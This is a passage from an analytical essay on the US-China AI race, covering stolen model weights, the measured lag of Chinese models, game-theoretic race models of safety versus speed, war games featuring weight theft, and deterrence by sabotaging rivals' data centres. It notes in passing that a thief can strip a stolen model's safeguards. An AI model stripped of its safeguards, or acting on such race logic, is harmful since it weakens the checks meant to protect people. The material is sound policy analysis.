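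The Gillis' two cases may exaggerate the trend. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that the Dreadnought mostly recombined known parts, and that China has mastered precision-guided weapons better than stealth. Since 2019, China has built a large fleet of J-20 stealth fighters and fitted them with Chinese engines. Complexity seems to have delayed China by a decade or more without stopping it.

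### What spies did for the Soviet bomb

In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that the United States was about to test. The Soviet Union tested a copy in August 1949. It had excellent physicists, and Stalin gave the project top priority. Yet the work took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original, as Mackenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

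Designing the atomic bomb had looked easy in theory. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised a colleague not to join Los Alamos because the task would be too simple, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that the engineering depends so heavily on tacit knowledge that the world could partly uninvent nuclear weapons if designers stopped passing on their skills.

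The spying still saved the Soviet Union time. The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence, two or three years later than it did. Other estimates of the time saved are closer to one or two years. Fuchs's description spared Soviet designers some dead ends, but they still had to find uranium, build reactors to turn it into plutonium, and develop the engineering skills themselves. Lavrentiy Beria, the security chief who ran the project, also suspected the intelligence might be a trap and had scientists check it.

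Stolen information is therefore worth most to a state that already has nearly everything else. Iraq bought much of the equipment for a bomb, but by the 1991 Gulf War it had still not solved all the problems of making one. China's position in AI is much closer to the Soviet Union's than to Iraq's. It has skilled researchers and large companies, and its main shortage is chips.

### What comes with a model's weights

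A state that copies a model's weights has the finished product, which works exactly as well as the original on suitable chips, whereas a state that copies a jet engine's drawings still has to build the engine. The weights also contain skills that would be tacit in a person. An experienced hacker may not be able to explain why a piece of code looks suspicious, but a model that has learned to spot such code will do so for anyone who has its weights.

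The Gillis' argument mostly doesn't apply to running a stolen or downloaded model. It applies better to training the next one, which takes working knowledge that the weights don't include, and to the military system around the model. The Gillis expected armed forces to need heavy investment and much trial and error to build AI into their weapons, because each new connection between a model, a sensor and a radio can fail in its own way.

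Elbaum argues that once rivals have similar models, the main difference between the rivals will be how fresh and specific their data is. A model that helps find ships in the Taiwan Strait needs recent images of those ships, and an army can't get them by stealing weights. The model also needs thorough testing, because a new version may lose a skill that an earlier one had. Elbaum thinks the Pentagon's testing already can't keep up with updates. Testing would be harder still for a thief, because the engineers who know where the model tends to fail still work for its developer.

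### Money and reorganisation

Armed forces also have to change how they work. Horowitz (2010) argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that to adopt a new way of fighting, a state needs both enough money to buy or build the technology and a military that can change its recruitment, training and operations to suit it.

Aircraft carriers show how much the second requirement matters. The Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918, but its admirals had built their careers on battleships and saw carriers mainly as bases for aircraft that spotted targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned carriers into mobile airfields, which transformed naval warfare. Carriers were also hard to copy, and the Soviet navy tried for decades and failed.

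*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2018) applies the same theory to AI. The Pentagon could adopt Project Maven fairly easily because software that analyses drone footage doesn't threaten anyone's status or change how a service fights. Replacing a few expensive aircraft with swarms of cheap drones would threaten fighter pilots, who dominate the US Air Force. Horowitz blames this kind of resistance for the American failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on carriers by itself. Commanders also have to trust a system before they will use it, and it is harder to trust a system when they can't predict or explain what it will do.

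This is a problem for a state that expects to benefit quickly from stolen weights, but it may be a bigger problem for the leader. An army that already thinks it is the best has less reason to reorganise. If a follower's army changes faster, it could get more out of a slightly older model than the leader gets from its newest one.

### Why abilities spread while the leader stays ahead

A follower that obtains nothing from the leader will still reach the leader's current abilities eventually, because training keeps getting cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy, which cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell because the amount of computing a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computing needed for this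 task every nine months.

They write a model's performance as

$$p = f_a\big(f_h(i)\big)$$

where $i$ is the money spent on training compute. The function $f_h$ turns money into computing operations, and $f_a$ turns operations into performance. Both improve over time, with two consequences. Reaching a given level of performance costs less each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The same budget also buys better performance each year, which they call the performance effect.

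Suppose a superpower, a mid-sized country and a university all want a model that can find serious flaws in software. The superpower can afford one first. A few years later the mid-sized country can train one too, and eventually so can the university. By then the superpower has a much better model, because every improvement that helped the others also helped the superpower.

The formula that converted distillation's compute saving into months can also roughly estimate how far a follower should lag behind the leader. The leader's compute advantage replaces the saving, and both sides are assumed to have equally good methods. If the American advantage is fivefold, as in the United Nations panel's figures, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the lag is only about eight months. Rhodium Group expects a twelvefold advantage in 2027 under strict chip controls, which would make the lag 13 months.

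That estimate holds only if the follower's methods are equally good. If they needed twice the compute for the same result, the lag would rise from eight months to twelve. National totals are also a poor guide to how many chips go into one model. Pilz and colleagues point out that leading developers have been increasing their spending faster than everyone else and keeping more of their methods secret, both of which lengthen the lag.

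### How far behind is China?

The measured lag is close to that estimate. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) is the source of the four-month figure for open-weight models. In September, a Mozilla report reached a similar figure for Chinese open models, as covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In late November, Ahmed (2026) gave a less favourable outlook for China in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, citing chip controls and the American crackdown on distillation.

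| Comparison | Period | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models | Since 2023 | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Edwards and Emberson |
| Open and closed models, hacking only | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese open models and the American frontier | September 2026 | 4 months | Mozilla |
| Chinese models and their competitors | Outlook in November 2026 | Up to 9 months | Ahmed |

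Epoch AI measures these lags on its combined capability index. Scores jump from one release to the next, so an American model rarely has exactly the same score as a new Chinese one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes three ways to handle this. An analyst can compare the Chinese model with the next American model above its score, which makes the lag look too short, or with the next one below, which makes it look too long. The third way, which scaling01 prefers, is to fit a smooth line through each country's results and compare the lines.

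The size of the gap between open and closed models depends a lot on whether it is measured in index points or in time. Edwards and Emberson found that open models were eight points behind, on average. Epoch AI also found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, eight points is about seven months of progress, which is longer than the four-month lag measured in time. Both figures can be right, because if closed models have just jumped ahead, an open model may be far behind in points but only a few months behind in time.

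The scores are also uncertain. The 90% confidence interval for OpenAI's o3 model is about three points wide, equivalent to nearly three months of progress. A lag calculated from a single pair of models could easily be wrong by a couple of months, so the differences between most of the estimates in the table may not be meaningful.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7%, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. Elbaum writes that the Stanford figure comes from Arena, a leaderboard where people choose between two models' answers, and that the gap was 17% in 2023.

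A percentage of an Arena rating has no clear meaning. Arena ratings work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two players matters. If the best American model had a rating of 1,500, a 2.7% gap would be about 40 points, and people would prefer the American model's answers to the Chinese model's about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave those preferences unchanged but cut the gap to 1.6%. The 2.7% figure also doesn't show how many months behind China is, or whether its models are worse at the things an army needs.

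### From the benchmark to the field

The gap between two armies depends on how quickly each puts new models into service. If the leader's army takes $a_L$ months to do this and the follower's takes $a_F$, then

$$\text{gap in the field} = \text{model lag} + a_F - a_L$$

Suppose Chinese models lag American ones by seven months. If the American forces take 18 months to adopt a model and the Chinese forces take 12, the gap in the field is only one month. If the Americans take 12 and the Chinese take 18, the gap is 13 months. Nobody outside the PLA has good figures for how long it takes to adopt a model, so a precise estimate of the model lag gives only a vague idea of the military lag.

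A state that adopts new models slowly can lose its entire lead. Elbaum notes that developers now release a new frontier model every four to six months. An army that needs a year to integrate one will always be using an old model, and its rival may have a similar one by the time it finishes. The Pentagon's 30-day target would solve this problem if the Pentagon could meet it for targeting and planning systems as well as chatbots.

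For many tasks, an old model may be good enough. Pilz and colleagues describe "performance ceilings", beyond which a better model adds little. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so later progress hardly mattered. Translating routine messages, filling in supply forms and recognising a tank in a clear photograph probably have similar ceilings. The researchers from PLA Unit 96941 who wanted summaries of military code were satisfied with what a Chinese model had learned from GPT-3.5.

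The newest model matters more when two sides compete directly, because a small advantage can decide the result. Hacking is the clearest example. Moonshot's K3 model did much worse than the best closed models in the British and American government tests on browser flaws, although the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that Moonshot says K3 is comparable to the best American models. A state with the better model could exploit flaws its rival can't find, or repair its own software before the rival catches up. The advantage lasts only until someone fixes the flaw or the rival gets an equally good model, so a lead of a few months matters.

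Military planning may be another area where a modest improvement in a model could make a sudden difference to the result. Pruet and colleagues describe traps in which a move looks good for several steps and then turns out badly. If a trap takes nine steps to become visible, it will catch a planner that looks eight steps ahead but not one that looks ten. This is plausible in a game with fixed rules, but in a real war neither side knows enough about the other to calculate that far ahead with any confidence.

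The number of copies of a model a state can run also matters, since a thousand copies of last year's model may find more flaws than ten copies of this year's. Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring how long a government would need to switch commercial data centres to national use in an emergency. A state could partly make up for having fewer chips by redirecting them faster, and the Chinese government's wider powers over its companies might help it do so.

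A short lead could matter most in weapons research. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold, which could eventually expose the submarines that carry nuclear missiles. At that speed, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of ordinary research. The leading state's navy would still have to build the sensors, install them on ships and train crews to use them. A follower that stole the designs would face the same problems China had with jet engines.

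## Is a race safer when the leader's progress leaks or when it stays secret?

A leak can narrow the gap between the leader and the follower, or change what each side believes about it. A thief who copies a model's weights brings the follower closer. If a spy learns that a company has finished a much stronger model but can't copy it, the gap stays the same, but the follower's government has a reason to panic. A leader that doesn't notice a theft will still believe it has plenty of time for testing.

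Both effects matter for safety because caution takes time. A developer that spends three more months testing a model gives its rivals three more months to catch up. The size of its lead determines how cautious it can be without being overtaken, and its beliefs about the lead influence how cautious it chooses to be.

### What happens when the lead shrinks

Much of the formal work on this question builds on a short technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

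$$c - s$$

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the winner's AI counts.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

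Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the follower can win only by choosing a little less than $s - \Delta$. Winning would then be worth about $s - \Delta$ to the follower, while letting the leader win would be worth $(1 - e)s$. The leader can take precautions up to the point where the follower would rather overtake it:

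$$s - \Delta = (1 - e)s \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

Safety can't exceed 1, so a lead larger than $e$ gives no further benefit.

For example, suppose enmity is 0.8 and the lead is 0.4, meaning the follower would have to give up 0.4 of its safety to catch up. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If a leak halves the lead to 0.2, the leader's safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75%.

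| Lead | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 87.5% |

A leader can lose half its lead and still be completely safe if it starts at 1.6, but not if it starts at 0.8. Nobody knows how to convert a real lead of four or seven months into these units, so the percentages are not forecasts. The mechanism is plausible, though, because a developer with a rival close behind has less time to spare.

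Leaks can also bring new competitors into the race. If enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because the best two of five teams are likely to be closer together than two teams picked at random. Publishing a model's weights could therefore be riskier than losing them to a single rival, if it created several serious developers. But most people who download a model can't afford to compete at the frontier.

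### What happens when teams know who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues also ask how the teams behave when they know less. They consider three cases, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and $\mu$. When $\mu$ is high, differences in capability matter a lot compared with the speed a team can gain by cutting corners.

When no team knows any capability, including its own, all of them choose the same safety level. With two teams, that level is $\mu/2e$, again with a maximum of 1. A team may not know its own capability because it can count its researchers and chips without knowing how hard the problem is. When each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability $c$ chooses $c/(1 + e)$, so weak teams take the most risk, because they suspect they are behind and try to make up for it. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader chooses $\Delta/e$, as before.

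Setting $\mu$ to 1.5 gives these average chances of disaster for two teams:

| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capability | 25% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 50% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 52% | 30% |

Complete ignorance is safest, because a team that can't tell whether it is behind has no special reason to gamble. But developers test their models and know roughly how good they are, so the realistic comparison is between the last two rows. Learning the rival's position makes the race slightly more dangerous between bitter enemies and slightly safer between milder ones. Both changes are far smaller than the effect of halving the lead in the earlier example. On these assumptions, a leader concerned about safety has much more reason to protect its weights than to hide its test scores from a rival.

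### When the better team can lose

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, and a weaker team sometimes finds the right idea first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the same set-up for two states but let the weaker one win sometimes. If state $i$ has score $k_i$ and its rival has $k_j$, then

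$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{\exp(m k_i)}{\exp(m k_i) + \exp(m k_j)}$$

where $m$ is how decisive a small advantage is. A state that is ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if $m$ is 1, 77% if it is 6 and 98% if it is 20.

Decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners is more likely to work, and so more tempting. Decisiveness also changes how knowing a rival's progress affects safety. Two states that learn they are far apart tend to compete less, while two that learn they are close cut safety drastically. When luck plays a large part, even close rivals gain little by cutting corners, so the danger of learning they are close falls quickly, while the benefit of learning they are far apart remains. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9 and $\mu$ at 1.44, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when $m$ is below about 6 and more dangerous above it.

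The older model disagrees because it assumes that the best score always wins. As $m$ grows without limit, the leader's safety converges on $\Delta/e$, as Armstrong and colleagues found. Someone who thinks a small advantage in AI decides the race should therefore want more secrecy about who is ahead than someone who expects the lead to change several times.

The evidence on how decisive the AI race is is mixed. The lead among American companies changes often, which suggests luck and timing matter. But Chinese models have trailed American ones since 2023, and developers have become confident that more compute and better training will produce better models. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this sort of confidence makes a race more decisive. They point out that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still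 publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could predict fairly well when they would have a bomb, and they were in much more of a hurry.

The same paper uses Cold War history to illustrate how information about a rival's progress can slow a race or speed it up. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented that build-up. Information had the opposite effect in the case of the Soviet satellite Sputnik, whose public launch showed that the race was close and led Washington to speed up a programme it had treated as a low priority. Both cases fit the paper's model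 well, but they are weak evidence that it is right because they were picked to illustrate it.

In an extension of the model, the loser also deploys the technology, so its precautions matter too. Both states then become less careful, because each bears all the lost speed from its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival. Stolen weights that give the follower a nearly equal model make this situation more likely, since two governments could then cause a disaster instead of one.

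A larger lead isn't always safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a follower that isn't very capable, or isn't very hostile, avoids a risky technology unless it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, related work by Stafford finds that a wider gap raises the risk when the rivals are bitter enemies. A follower with little to lose may then deploy something dangerous, which the simple formula $s = \Delta/e$ doesn't account for.

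### Do people cut corners when they fall behind?

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They paired participants recruited online and asked each to run a company competing with their partner's. In every round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned 1.4 more points per round, whatever the opponent did. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company furthest ahead at the end won 100 points.

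A winner could lose all its points, and the probability rose with the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for instance, a winner that had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The researchers registered two predictions in advance, and neither held. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%. Players' scores on a separate test of their appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the later rounds, using 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

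The clearest pattern was that players copied their opponents. When two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, that player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 80% higher if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The effect of falling behind was weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant, and in another version of the analysis it was not significant. If the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimates imply that being ahead made another Unsafe choice slightly more likely.

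The experiment let every player see both companies' progress and past choices, so it can't show whether secrecy would have helped. It does suggest that information about a rival's behaviour matters as well as information about its capability. A developer that learns its rival is skipping safety tests could start skipping them too, or become more careful if it learns that the rival is being careful. Players also seemed to take more risks as they fell further behind, which complicates the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a follower far behind takes fewer risks than one close behind. But the players were risking only their own points in a game that usually lasted about nine rounds, and a government that could lose its population might behave differently.

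### Theft in the war games

War games are less controlled than experiments, but they let players steal, bluff and attack. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually formed four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn, a team divided its research effort among projects and chose up to two other actions, which it could keep secret. A facilitator decided what happened, often by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game was AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

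Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events in the games. Governments hacked companies, bribed employees and sometimes pooled hacking resources with friendly firms. The timing of a theft mattered a great deal. When one alliance led in AI and the other in hacking, a successful theft in the final turn could suddenly erase the AI lead, and the game often became much less stable.

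In games where all research was public, the technology companies almost always raced each other. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same turn, and the facilitator then rolled separately for the safety of each system. If two systems each have an independent 20% chance of failing badly, the chance that at least one does is 36%. No team in any of the 43 games delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator nearly always offered the choice.

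Secrecy was also dangerous. In quite a few games, the alliance that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing its project. The attackers had usually found out about the project through published research or spying, so they knew enough to be frightened but didn't yet have the technology.

These results depend heavily on the people who ran the games. The three facilitators helped design the rules, decided the outcomes and wrote the paper. They had completed reports for only 17 of the 43 sessions and relied partly on memory for the rest. The rules also made hacking a resource that players could build up, so it is not surprising that they used it often. Still, many of the players worked in AI or were training to, and their frequent choice to attack is a reason to take the possibility of such attacks seriously.

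### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman turn that possibility into a dilemma for anyone who wants the United States to race to superintelligence. They don't claim that superintelligence would decide a war. They borrow that assumption from people who favour racing and argue that it defeats the case for a race:

1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, even over a rival with nuclear weapons.
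2. Governments understand this and care above all about their own survival.
3. If a rival can spy on the leader's project well enough to keep up, the leader doesn't get its decisive advantage.
4. If the rival can't keep up, it faces being at the leader's mercy and has a reason to attack the project before it succeeds.

So leaks stop a project from securing the lead, but preventing them gives rivals a reason to attack. A rival might begin by hacking the data centres or bombing them with conventional weapons, hoping that the leader would rather lose the project than start a nuclear war.

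Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons a rival might not attack the leader. The rival might not realise what superintelligence means, but then the leader has no one to race. The leader might hide its progress, but they doubt that such a large project could stay secret. Or the rival might think it could still win, and so prefer racing to attacking. That would require a very close race, and the leader would then lack the spare time for safety that a comfortable lead was supposed to provide.

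The argument is weakest between its third and fourth premises, because spying can partly work. If it kept a rival three months behind instead of twelve, whether the rival felt safe would depend on whether three months was enough for the leader to gain a decisive advantage. The most dangerous case is probably when spies learn how well the leader is doing but can't copy the technology. The rival then has a reason to attack and no way to catch up, much like the losing teams in the war games.

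The first premise is also disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence. If Fearon is right, a secure project would not threaten the rival's survival, and an attack would make much less sense. But Rendall and colleagues point out that a government that wrongly feared a first strike might still act rashly in a crisis. The United States faced a similar choice in the early 1960s, when it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not go through with it.

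Spying may also help states trust each other. Katzke and Futerman think that two states aware of these dangers would both prefer not to race, so long as each believed the other was holding back. Their illustrative numbers give each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let $p$ be the probability that the rival is holding back. Holding back is then worth $10p$ on average and racing is worth $2p + (1 - p)$, so a state should hold back if

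$$10p > 1 + p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \tfrac{1}{9}$$

A state would hold back if it saw at least an 11% chance that its rival was doing the same. That threshold is low because of the assumption that racing while the rival holds back is worth very little. If it were worth 9 instead of 2, the threshold would rise to 50%, and if it were worth more than 10, each state would race whatever it believed about the other.

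Intelligence can raise that confidence, but it is hard to collect only the reassuring information. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating also expose military secrets. An inspector inside an AI company could check that it wasn't training a forbidden model and learn several useful training methods in the process. Satellite pictures would expose fewer secrets, but they are a much weaker check.

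### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of attack to keep the peace. Its authors, an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of Scale AI, call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start by secretly spoiling a training run, move on to open cyberattacks and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Because every state would expect this response, none would make the attempt.

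Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI superpowers are already in this position, because large AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. They want governments to make it more stable by stating clearly what they would do at each stage, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see more of what happens inside the centres.

The proposal relies on leaks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) points out that each side must be able to see and sabotage what the other is doing. A state that can't see into its rival's data centres may miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless commercial project. It would also have to decide when a commercial project becomes a bid for dominance, which is difficult when companies train more powerful models every few months anyway.

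Leaked weights could make sabotage useless. Bombing a data centre can stop a training run, but it can't destroy a copy of a finished model that is already running in another country. Sabotage therefore works best before a project has anything worth stealing, which is also when rivals can be least sure what the project will achieve.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept that successful deterrence would slow both sides down, but they worry about escalation. They also warn that if AI projects became very hard to hack or infiltrate, quiet sabotage would stop working and the only remaining threat would be a missile strike. Security at RAND's highest level would protect a model from theft, but it could also push a frightened rival towards a much more dangerous attack.

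States have sometimes sabotaged each other's weapons projects. Barnett and Scher mention Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's programme, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. But Germany was already at war with the Allies, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. These cases show that sabotage is possible, but they are poor guides to how the United States or China would respond to the destruction of its most valuable data centre.

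### Could leaks calm a race?

If everybody gets the leader's advances quickly, nobody gains much by being first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) works out an extreme version of this argument. In it, three companies race from AI that can automate software work on AI to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule setting their pace would extend the race to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%, mainly by giving safety research more time to catch up.

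Gan finds that the companies would choose the slower pace without any rule if each published its findings immediately. No company could get ahead, so there would be no reward for speed. Each company's research would also advance everyone's models, so each would face all the extra danger its work created, whereas a secretive company faces only part of it. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from another group's scenario, so the precise results matter less than these two incentives.

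Ordinary leakage is a poor substitute for immediate publication, because a company whose rivals catch up in four months still gets four months of better sales and can keep that advantage only by continuing to advance. Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late and keep some research private. Military rivalry adds a further difficulty, since two hostile armies with the same AI can still compete over who uses it faster, even if each is relieved that the other has no secret superweapon.

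The case for leaking information about *progress* is stronger. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can hold AI development to the pace of safety research because a disaster would ruin them both. This restraint is harder to sustain if a company can hide a new capability until it deploys it. Suppose both have agreed to work at half speed, and a new capability stays hidden for six months. A company that secretly works at full speed will be ahead by three months of full-speed progress before its rival notices. If the capability stayed hidden for only one month, the lead would be about two weeks, and cheating would be much less attractive. The two economists think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

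Leaks can carry safety methods too. The model by Armstrong and colleagues needs only a small change to show how much this could help. Let $k$ be the amount of speed that a team gives up for complete safety, so that its score is $c - ks$. The leader's safety then becomes

$$s = \frac{\Delta}{ke}$$

A better safety method reduces $k$. In the earlier example, a leak halved the lead from 0.4 to 0.2 and raised the chance of disaster from 50% to 75%. If the same leak also gave both sides a safety method that halved $k$, the chance of disaster would return to 50%. If only the safety method leaked, the lead would stay at 0.4 and the chance of disaster would fall to zero.

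In practice, thieves have little reason to look for safety methods, and American companies already publish a good deal about safety testing. Stealing weights is a particularly bad way to spread caution, because a thief can remove the model's safeguards. Deliberate sharing makes more sense, because a company can publish a test for deception, or a way to monitor AI agents, without publishing the model it was designed for. Some safety methods also make models more useful, so sharing them might still shrink the leader's lead. Under the formula, sharing a method lowers the risk as long as it reduces what developers give up for safety by a larger percentage than it reduces the lead.

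A leader could also ask for something in return for sharing its discoveries. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a pact in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is similar in that most countries forgo nuclear weapons and get help with civilian nuclear power. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement if each side gains more by keeping it than by breaking it. When the rewards for being first are very high, however, it works only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too large nor too small. Theft makes the bargain harder to strike, because a follower that can steal the leader's discoveries has less reason to give anything up for them.

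## Can a leader slow down while its rival keeps learning from it?

A leader might want to slow down before its rival agrees to a bargain. The usual objection is that the rival would carry on and take the lead. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Even so, Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes both companies and countries as under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

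One reply is that a rival learning from the leader will have less to learn once the leader slows down, so it will slow down too. If so, the leakage that makes a lead hard to keep also makes pausing safer. How much safer depends on how much of the rival's progress comes from the leader rather than its own research.

### After the leader stops

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* puts numbers on this. It measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where AI outperforms human scientists in every field. The leader starts at 0 and the follower, six months behind, at −0.0585. With $t$ in months, the follower's progress is

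$$\dot{F}_B = a \cdot 2^{t/12} \cdot 10^{F_B} + \delta\,(F - F_B)$$

The first term is the follower's own research. It doubles every year as the country adds chips, and it also speeds up as the follower's models get better at helping with research. The second term is diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month. Gan's fitted values are $a = 0.001616$ and $\delta = 0.1063$, so at the start:

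- own research adds $0.001616 \times 10^{-0.0585} = 0.00141$ a month
- diffusion adds $0.1063 \times 0.0585 = 0.00622$ a month

Diffusion therefore supplies 0.00622 out of 0.00763, or 81% of the follower's initial progress.

Now suppose the leader stops completely. Running the equation forward gives this path:

| Months after the leader stops | Gap remaining | Follower's speed, compared with the start | Share of progress from diffusion |
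|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| 3 | 66% | 77% | 70% |
| 6 | 39% | 60% | 53% |
| 9 | 18% | 49% | 30% |
| 12 | 0% | 42% | 0% |

In this scenario the reply is half right. When the leader stops, the follower loses more than half its speed, and a six-month lead lasts 12 months. But the follower's own research continues, so the leader loses its lead if it stops for more than 12 months.

### If nothing leaked

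Suppose the leader stopped and also managed to close every leak, so that $\delta = 0$. The catch-up time $T$ then follows in four steps:

1. Put the capability terms on one side: $10^{-F_B}\,dF_B = a \cdot 2^{t/12}\,dt$.
2. Integrate the left side from −0.0585 to 0, which gives $(10^{0.0585} - 1)/\ln 10 = 0.0626$.
3. Integrate the right side from 0 to $T$, which gives $0.0280 \times (2^{T/12} - 1)$.
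4. Set the two equal. Then $2^{T/12} = 3.24$, and $T$ is about 20 months.

A general formula in Gan's appendix gives the same answer when the follower has 13.1% of the leader's research capacity, as in the calibration. The result also fits Gan's figure of 14.9 months for a leader that halves diffusion.

However, the paper has another case with no diffusion in which the follower catches up in only six months. That follower keeps pace through its own research, so it doesn't slow down when the leader stops.

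| Follower, six months behind | Time to catch a stopped leader |
|---|---|
| Gets 81% of its progress from the leader | 12 months |
| The same follower, after the leader halves diffusion | 14.9 months |
| The same follower, after the leader ends diffusion | 20.3 months |
| Has always kept pace through its own research | 6 months |

While the leader keeps advancing, a follower that depends on it and one that doesn't both stay six months behind, so the lag alone doesn't show which type a follower is. If the leader stops, the dependent follower takes 12 months to catch up, while the independent one takes six. Closing leaks helps only if the follower was using them.

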